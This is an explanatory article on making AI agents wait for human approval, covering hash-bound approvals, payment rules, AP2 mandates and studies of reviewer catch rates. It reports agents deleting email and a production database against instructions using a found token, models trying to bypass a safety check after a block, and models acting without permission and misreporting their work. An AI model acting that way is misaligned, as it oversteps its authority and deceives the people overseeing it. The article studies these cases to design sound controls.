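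Approvals are often stored in a separate system from the one that carries out the action, which creates a similar gap. In one arrangement, the software asked an authorisation service for permission and then wrote to the database without checking again. When someone revoked the permission in between, the write still went ahead. The office agent's payment has the same weakness, because no single operation covers both the firm's approval records and the bank. Immediately before sending the instruction, the firm can check that the invoice is still unpaid and the approval still stands. This makes the gap very short but doesn't close it.

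A version guard is probably the better choice for an irreversible action on a record that seldom changes, since it also catches some hazards that nobody foresaw and will rarely block without reason. On a record that changes often, it would block so often that a condition guard is more practical, provided someone keeps the condition up to date. A firm can also use both and send the action back to a reviewer if the version has changed.

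### Keeping the language model out of the check

A version guard requires the number of the version that the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues compared taking this number from the runtime's record of what it had shown the model with taking it from what the model wrote in its proposal. No unsafe writes got through when the guard used the runtime's record, but 4.9% of all decisions led to one when it used the model's number.

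The unsafe writes came from models that miscopied the version number. If the record is at version 17 and the model writes 18, a harmful change that moves the record to 18 makes the two match, and the guard allows the write. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and had unsafe writes in 14.7% of decisions. Models that copied the number accurately stayed at or below 1.1%. A stronger model would presumably make fewer copying errors, but the runtime already has the right number, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

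In the simulator, the models' confidence was also no help, separating safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as a coin toss. This is unsurprising because the models had no information about what had changed.

An agent's behavior after a block depends heavily on the message it gets from the runtime. Zheng and colleagues replayed 1,839 blocked actions, none of which was safe to retry, with four small models. When the message reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2% of the time. An up-to-date copy cut this to 26.6%. A message that a safety condition had failed, with the current record attached, cut it to 5.2%, and naming the condition cut it to 1.6%. The guard would still block the retries, but if each one goes to a reviewer, a vague error message can double the reviewer's work.

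### Binding an approval to exact content

A commit guard handles changes in circumstances after approval, but the action itself can also change. To prevent a changed action from running under the old approval, the runtime has to *bind* the approval to the action's content, usually with a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from that content. Changing even one digit of the content changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct different content with the same hash.

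For the invoice, the runtime writes the payee, account number, amount and date in a fixed format and hashes the result. It shows the reviewer this record and, if the reviewer approves, saves the hash with the approval. At commit, it hashes the payment it is about to send and compares the two hashes. If the account number has changed, the hashes differ and the runtime stops the payment. The format must be fixed because the same payment with its fields in another order would produce a different hash and a false alarm.

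Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give a definition of binding that comes down to one line. If the reviewer approved action *a*, and action *a*′ runs on the strength of that approval, then

*h*(*a*′) = *h*(*a*)

where *h* is the hash. They audited agent runtimes in 2026 and found that in four of the eight whose binding they could measure, the action that ran could differ from the one that had been approved.

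The hash has to cover everything that determines the action's effect. If the hash for "email the supplier with invoice.pdf attached" covers only the file's name, someone can replace the file after approval without changing the hash. An approval to delete "records more than seven years old" has a similar problem because more records meet that description every day, so the hash has to cover a stored list of the exact records.

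Binding alone does not stop an agent from repeating an approved action. If the agent finds the invoice apparently unpaid on Monday and submits the identical payment again, the hash still matches. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also require each approval to carry a unique number and an expiry time, and to allow at most one execution. The runtime has to use up the approval and release the action together. If it marks the approval as used only after the bank has accepted the payment, a crash in between leaves a valid approval for a payment that has already been made. Marking the approval first does less harm, because a crash then leaves the invoice unpaid.

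Expiry limits *T*. At 0.1 relevant changes an hour, an approval that expires after one hour has at most about a 10% chance of going stale before use, compared with 91% for one that expires after a day. But an approval followed by an overnight hold has to remain valid until morning, so expiry cannot replace the commit guard in that case.

### The European rule for payments

European law requires a form of binding when people pay online. The rule is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets standards for *strong customer authentication*, meaning checking a payer's identity with something such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. A successful check produces an authentication code, and the regulation calls the tie between that code and the payment *dynamic linking*.

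Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the payer's bank or other payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee, and the provider may accept it only for the payment the payer agreed to. Any change to either detail makes the code invalid. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, so a provider can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or something similar.

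If nobody knows the final amount in advance, the code must be specific to the maximum that the payer has agreed to. For a batch of payments, it must be specific to the total and to the payees. One questioner told the European Banking Authority (EBA) that this is hard to implement because a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. A batch code is also tied less closely to what the payer approved, because two suppliers' amounts could be swapped without changing the total or the payees. A firm that supervises an agent should therefore bind every line of the batch separately.

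The rule has exceptions. Payment providers may skip strong authentication for repeat payments to a payee the customer has already confirmed, for payments their risk analysis rates as low-risk, and for payments businesses make through dedicated corporate systems that the authorities consider secure enough. A firm therefore cannot assume that its bank applies dynamic linking to every payment its agent prepares. Dynamic linking also does not help if the invoice carried a fraudster's account number from the start, because the payer will see and approve the fraudster's details and get a valid code.

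The 2018 standards still apply, although a replacement for the wider law on payment services is close. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will cover strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) noted a few days later that the European Parliament still had to vote and that nothing was law yet. The regulation's measures will start to apply between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor.

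### Google's protocol for agents that shop

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the same idea to agents that buy things. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in and proving identity. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), the Alliance announced two new working groups on 28 April, one on how agents authenticate and one on payments. Version 0.1 of AP2 supported purchases only when the buyer was present, but the current version, 0.2, also covers purchases made in the buyer's absence.

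AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a product page. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code, with no language model involved, to perform all the checks.

The permission consists of signed digital documents, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls *mandates*. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. A payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and covers how much they may pay, to whom and from which card or account.

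When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price. The agent passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The buyer sees the final purchase there and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates, each of which contains the hash of the merchant's signed record. Before taking payment, the merchant checks that the hash still matches the latest version of the basket. If the price has gone up in the meantime, the hashes differ and the purchase stops.

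A buyer who will be away signs *open* mandates, which limit what the agent may do, because the basket doesn't exist yet and can't be approved. These mandates can list acceptable products, merchants and cards, and set a price range, a total budget, a range of dates or a number of repeat purchases. They also name the agent's cryptographic key, so that nobody else can use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs *closed* mandates for that exact basket and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the limits.

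In one example from the documentation, a buyer gives an agent one hour to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from a named shop for up to $200. The agent finds them for $199 and buys them. The purchase would fail the check if the trainers cost $201, came from a different shop or were bought the next day.

An open mandate therefore works much like ShiftGuard's condition guard. It allows harmless changes, such as a price that moves from $190 to $199, and it tests the buyer's conditions at the moment of purchase. It also has the same weakness, because the merchant can check only the limits that the buyer set. If the buyer buys the same trainers in a shop that afternoon, the agent's purchase of a second pair still satisfies every limit.

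AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. This is easy for a task that takes an hour, but another of AP2's examples, an instruction to buy shoes when the price drops below $100, might take months. The buyer's needs can change in that time while the mandate stays valid. It helps a little that a merchant can refuse a basket when it cannot tell whether the contents meet the buyer's wishes, and bring the buyer back to approve the final purchase. The purchase then goes through an ordinary approval gate.

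AP2's protection against reuse is weaker than its binding. An agent that has used an open mandate for one purchase must not present it for another until it has received a signed receipt showing that the first was rejected. This rule applies to the agent, which AP2 counts among the possible attackers. The specification allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. Limits on repeat purchases and total budgets also depend on someone keeping a tally, since the new amount plus everything already spent must not exceed the maximum. A firm that gives an agent an open mandate should make sure that the payment company or the firm's own runtime keeps the tally, and that the agent cannot change it.

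## Telling an agent to wait compared with making it wait

AP2's rule against reusing a mandate works only if the agent obeys it. A wait before the commit can have the same weakness, depending on where the builder puts it. The builder can write in the office agent's instructions that it should prepare the £4,800 payment and hold it until the manager agrees. The runtime can instead hold the payment and give the agent no way to release it. Or the bank can accept the payment instruction but pay only after the manager confirms in the bank's own app.

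| Where the wait is | What has to go wrong for the payment to leave early | What the wait covers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The model loses, misreads or disregards the sentence | Anything the sentence can describe |
| The runtime | The agent reaches the bank by another route, someone turns the check off, or the builder put the payment tool in the wrong class | Calls that pass through the runtime |
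| The receiving service | The service has a second interface without the wait, or the agent has the manager's login | Every request of that type, whoever sends it |

If the wait exists only in the instructions, one mistake by the model is enough to skip it. A small error rate adds up over many tasks. If a model waits as instructed in 99.9% of tasks (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 independent tasks is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

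A gap in the runtime or the bank's interface lets through every call that takes that route, so while it lasts it is worse than an agent sometimes ignoring an instruction to wait. But an engineer can find the gap, close it and test that it is closed.

### An email agent told only to suggest

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, relied on an instruction to stop an agent from acting on her email without approval. On 23 February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes her posts on X. The agent started deleting mail anyway.

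The same set-up had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much bigger. A language model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task produces more text than fits, the runtime has to drop or summarise some of it, which seems to be how the instruction to wait was lost. The agent's access to the mailbox hadn't changed, so it could still delete messages.

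Yue told the agent to stop, and it kept going. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Her message to stop was no stronger than her original rule, because both were text for the model to take into account, whereas shutting down the program does not depend on the model.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This is weak evidence that the rule was still in its context window during the deletions. Her question restated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer even if the rule was no longer there.

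The agent only had to make suggestions, which requires permission to read mail but not to delete it. With read-only access, a lost instruction would have caused at most some failed requests.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Some press accounts date the deletion a day later, and they disagree about what happened to the backups. Two first-hand accounts settle most of the details. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about the deletion on X, and Railway, which hosted the database, published a technical account by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

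Crane had given a routine task to Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* explains that the task was in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live system. The agent came across a credential that didn't match and looked for a way to fix it. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to call volumeDelete, a command in Railway's API that deletes a *volume*, the storage that holds a database. The incident took nine seconds.

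This agent had also been told to wait. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent's rules forbade destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the rules it had broken.

No software enforced those rules. The agent could send commands straight from Crane's machine to Railway, and the token gave access to everything in the Railway account. Railway also offers single-project tokens that customers can limit to one environment, and a token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume. Abdelwahab accepts part of the blame, because Railway didn't make it obvious which token to choose and the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

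When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing projects, the deletion took effect after 48 hours, and the customer could undo it in the meantime. The same request through the API deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation and no way to undo it. The lack of a delay had been useful to some customers, whose automated deployment scripts relied on the API carrying out requests immediately.

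Railway's staff already knew about this difference. Eleven days earlier, a customer had reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*), and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer described the deletion as a personal mistake, and a delay in the API would have helped them as much as PocketOS.

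Crane objected that the API had not required a confirmation, such as typing "DELETE". That alone would probably have added little protection, since a program that can send a deletion request can usually send the confirmation too. A confirmation works as an approval gate only if it must come through a channel the agent can't use, such as the manager's phone. The 48-hour delay would have worked better here because Crane, by his own account, had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

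The loss looked permanent at first. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the latest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway then restored the database, two days after the deletion according to Mallett, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back. The deletion made the customer's backups appear unavailable in the dashboard, which helps explain why several accounts describe them as destroyed. Railway also keeps separate copies off site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters.

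Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. Another customer, sungkhum, asked about the risk in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a reply confirmed the two-day grace period. Tom's Hardware reported that the two companies were also working together on Railway's tools.

A host can delay the deletion of a whole volume, but that delay doesn't cover commands run inside the database. In another Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted a group of tables with such a command and asked for the same kind of rescue. The reply called this a very different case because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API.

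### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how agents behave when no software stops them from exceeding their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases of agents doing more than their users authorised, and developed them into 286 simulated tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. Posting a reply from the user's account counts as overstepping. The agent could finish every task without overstepping, and a simulated user was available to answer questions.

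Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent runtimes, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall.

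The 19.2% figure does not measure how often agents break an explicit order to wait, like Yue's. In the forum task, for example, the user never mentions posting. The figure also does not apply to everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance for each task, so they may have missed others.

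Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. After adjustment for model, runtime, reasoning effort and type of work, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had asked. Asking may not be the cause, because tasks with easily recognised limits could lead to both more questions and less overstepping, and the adjustment does not rule this out.

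Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user before finishing in 8.3% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%. A firm that relies on the agent to ask may therefore have a much weaker or stronger control after it changes models.

### What a written confirmation policy adds

Developers can also give an agent a *confirmation policy*, a written instruction on when it must stop and get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without such a policy on simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous requests and records that were easy to confuse, but each could be completed safely. The comparison reports the share of bad outcomes, not how often the model asked for confirmation.

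| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

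The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, a large gain from a written instruction. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it. With the policy, Astra's rate was still 4.3%. Everyday tasks should produce fewer errors, but a payment sent by mistake may be impossible to recover.

OpenAI also tested what models do after software blocks an action. Its coding tool, Codex, has a runtime check called Auto-review, in which a second model examines certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. After a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the check. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

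Both models were more persistent when they met an ordinary obstacle, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tests were mostly low, and OpenAI ran them without its wider safeguards. But the PocketOS agent did much the same when it met the mismatched credential. A firm that blocks one route to an action should expect an agent to try others, and not leave a password or token where the agent can find it.

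A runtime check also fails if someone turns it off. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases where the user had enabled full access and run it without a sandbox. The model wiped the user's home directory while trying to change the setting for a temporary directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. Instructions to ask first are little help when the model doesn't realise that an action is destructive.

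Results for one model don't reliably predict how the next will behave. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. In one of the card's examples, a user authorised the deletion of three remote machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, and the user may have lost unsaved work. A runtime that tied the approval to the machines' names would have blocked the substitution.

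Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that GPT-6 Astra was a clear improvement, but that OpenAI withheld its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that the model had also acted without users' permission and failed to report accurately what it had done.

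The next release did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agents' work, but OpenAI found that it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That is a problem for a reviewer who depends on the agent's own account of what it has done.

### The case for trained-in asking

A model that has learned to ask can stop before an action that nobody foresaw. PocketOS could hardly have written a runtime rule for every command that a forgotten token made possible. If the agent had asked Crane about the mismatched credential, the token and the missing delay would not have mattered. Fixed rules can also be too coarse. In Zhang and colleagues' forum task, a rule that allowed the agent to use the website would also have allowed the reply.

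Training an agent to ask may also cause fewer interruptions than a rule that stops every action of a certain type. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can keep doing other work while it waits for an answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions.

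Telling an agent to wait before consequential decisions depends on the model recognising which decisions are consequential. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly with 91 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the forbidden action caused direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when there was direct harm and 20.8% when there was none, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were therefore not reliably more careful when more was at stake. GPT-6 Astra, which was not tested in that study, may be better at this, since it took no destructive actions in OpenAI's workplace tests.

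Flexibility is a good reason to let the agent add stops, but not to let it remove them. The office agent might query a £200 invoice because the supplier's account number has changed, even if no rule covers a payment that small. The runtime would still hold the £4,800 payment for the manager, whatever the model concluded about it. Auto-review combines judgment and enforcement differently, by having a separate model assess the command and the runtime carry out its decision. That model can also be wrong, but the agent doing the work can't bypass it just by forgetting an instruction.

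### What incident reports leave out

Prevented harms rarely become news, so we cannot tell from a collection of incidents how often a control works. The public heard about Yue's inbox and PocketOS's database because nothing had made the agents wait. If Railway's API had held the deletion for 48 hours, Crane could have cancelled it and might never have written about it.

Suppose agents attempt *N* harmful actions and a control stops a share *b* of them. The number that cause harm is

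*N*(1 − *b*)

Ten incidents could result from ten attempts with no control, or from 1,000 attempts with a control that stops 99% of them. Someone who knows only the number of incidents cannot tell which happened.

The published cases are also a selective sample. Zhang and colleagues took their 44 cases from public English-language sources and note that these may reflect which failures people document and share. Developers have some choice over what they disclose. OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, in September 2026 and published six reports under it on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. People who describe an incident may also have their own interests. Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion also promotes the company's safer tools for agents.

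A single incident, the customer's mistake on 13 April, was enough to show that Railway's API had no delay, and Railway could have added one before the PocketOS agent encountered the same problem. But to find out how often a wait prevents harm, a firm needs its own records of every action the runtime held, what the reviewer decided and whether the action would have been a mistake.

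## What people catch when they review an agent's action

Researchers can make up for the missing records by planting mistakes. They then know how many wrong actions each reviewer saw, so they can calculate the *catch rate*, the share of those actions that the reviewer refused. Published rates range from about one in seven to well over half, depending on who reviewed the actions, what they saw and how often something was wrong.

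### Planted mistakes

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve individual actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a switch to an automated check and supported it with a test of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command would not run even if approved.

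Only 143 testers refused the agent's action, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number blocked to 943. But Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

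Real users might do better or worse than these testers. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

People with no software background did much better in a simulation of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused about 60% of the unrequested actions and approved 94% of the ones the task required.

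Participants' answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted whether the original task called for an action, not whether the person would have regretted it. A traveller might be happy about the phone call, for example. Excluding the phone call, the group's catch rate rises to 68%.

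Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in the text of a command. More than a third of Yan's prompts were for actions the participants hadn't requested, which gave them a reason to keep checking, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much each of these differences mattered, but in ordinary work, bad actions are presumably much closer to one per session than one in three prompts.

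Cutting the number of prompts did not help Yan's participants catch more unrequested actions. A second group answered only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight of the required actions, and this group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were later prompted about the unrequested actions, they approved 67%. That figure leaves out everyone who had chosen "never" for a category, so it probably overstates the difference from the other groups. The first group spent less than two and a half minutes in total on its decisions, which is too short to test what happens when a reviewer gets tired.

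### Checking the plan and checking each step

A reviewer can check an agent's plan before it starts, or each action just before it runs. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both in a two-by-two design with 248 people, about 60 per group. Participants either could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it, and they either reviewed each action or let the agent run by itself. Those who reviewed actions could approve one, send the agent feedback, or choose a different action and fill in its details.

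All participants worked through the same six tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, so its error rate is out of date. How people react to a plausible plan with a fault in it has probably changed less.

The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Task | What was wrong | No involvement | Approved each action | Edited the plan | Did both |
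|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | An action in the plan did not match the task | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair booking | An action in the plan did not match the task | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Changing an alarm | Nothing in the plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Nothing in the plan | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
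| Planning a trip | Good plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages hardly differ, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Involving people improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others.

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent could perform only one action per step, so when both exchanges were in one step, it left one out. People who could only approve actions couldn't split the step, and all of them got the wrong result. Those who could edit the plan had a button for splitting steps and a tutorial that explained the one-action rule, but only 10% to 13% of them got both exchanges done.

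Approving each action helped most with the trip. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, and reviewers could see this when the choice came up for approval. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, though more than three-quarters of these reviewers still ended up with a wrong result.

The plan for the alarm task was correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. A firm that adds a reviewer therefore has to count the good actions the reviewer spoils as well as the bad ones they stop. Participants who took part in both stages also reported a heavier mental load.

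He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They called this trust *calibrated* if a person trusted a plan that experts had given full marks, or distrusted one that fell short:

calibrated = 1 if (trust = yes and quality = 5) or (trust = no and quality < 5), otherwise 0

Quality is scored from 1 to 5. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time. Three of the six original plans were faultless and three were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

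The results for individual tasks suggest that many people came close to trusting every plan. Trust was calibrated in 75% to 97% of cases when the original plan was good, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed. The two groups that could not edit the plans saw the flawed ones exactly as the agent had written them, and distrusted them only about 13% of the time.

This is close to the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but the two numbers measure different things. The credit-card plan was flawed but still produced the right result in 78% of runs with no human involvement, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked unless someone edited it. In the groups that could not edit, 80% to 89% of people trusted it.

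### How developers treat real prompts

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up. A single coding task could produce dozens of approval prompts.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. This sounds like proof that nobody reads them, but most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval. Suppose a share *p* of prompts is harmful, users refuse a share *c* of the harmful ones, and they refuse a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then

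refusal rate = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how many harmful actions users catch. If one approval prompt in 100 is for a harmful action (an invented figure), a refusal rate of 3% could mean that users catch every harmful action and also refuse 2% of the harmless ones, or that they catch none and refuse 3% of the harmless ones at random.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. A plan is easier to read than a command, and it comes at a natural break in the work. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it contains an error.

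In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read each request carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found the requests so similar that "after that, I stopped caring".

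Most respondents said they reviewed some requests more closely than others. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds at unexpected ones. This is sensible, provided the prompt makes clear when an action will delete something.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to be much more careful when approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or contacting outside services, without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference could easily be due to chance.

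Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear more stories and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers, for six of the seven types of action.

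Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents developers in general. People probably overstate their care more often than they understate it, so they may be somewhat less careful than the surveys suggest.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. In an Anthropic study reported by Blockchain News, new users automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by the time they had completed about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over those sessions, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one round of work by the agent in response to the user.

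This may reflect a change from checking beforehand to watching and intervening. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupted in nine of every 100 turns, nearly double the five for new users, but that still left 91 turns uninterrupted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, which is closer to Anthropic's figure for new users.

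Developers also interrupt agents more often over mistakes than over danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Watching an agent can work well for code, because a developer can usually reverse a bad edit a minute later. It does not work for an action that becomes final immediately. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and the office agent would send its email to the supplier even faster. Approving such actions automatically removes a person's only chance to prevent the harm.

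Reports of damage show that many users give up the chance to review an agent's action before it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not show what would happen. A few reports involved both.

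In most of the 105 reports, nobody reviewed the action. Like other collections of incidents, the reports leave out actions that reviewers refused, so they provide little evidence of how well people review when they try. Most of the blame in the reports does not fall on users. Zhong and colleagues found faults in the software around the model in 218 reports and in the model itself in 168, with many reports counted in more than one category.

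Users permanently lost at least some files in 40% of the cases where the report made clear whether recovery was possible.

### Showing the effect instead of the command

The 31 uninformative approvals have a remedy that does not depend on people trying harder. The prompts in those reports displayed a command, and the user had to work out its effect. Zhong and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's Codex. A user asks the agent to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, one folder above the project. Codex asks permission to run a one-line script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement, and searches the file for both words afterwards. The part that matters sits in the middle:

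`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

The user can approve this once or tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, the command for editing files in place. The second choice permits much more, because the same command could overwrite a password file.

A prompt that described the effect might read:

> Change 1 file outside the project: /home/user/foo
> Line 1: "hello" becomes "replaced"
> You can undo this until you confirm it.

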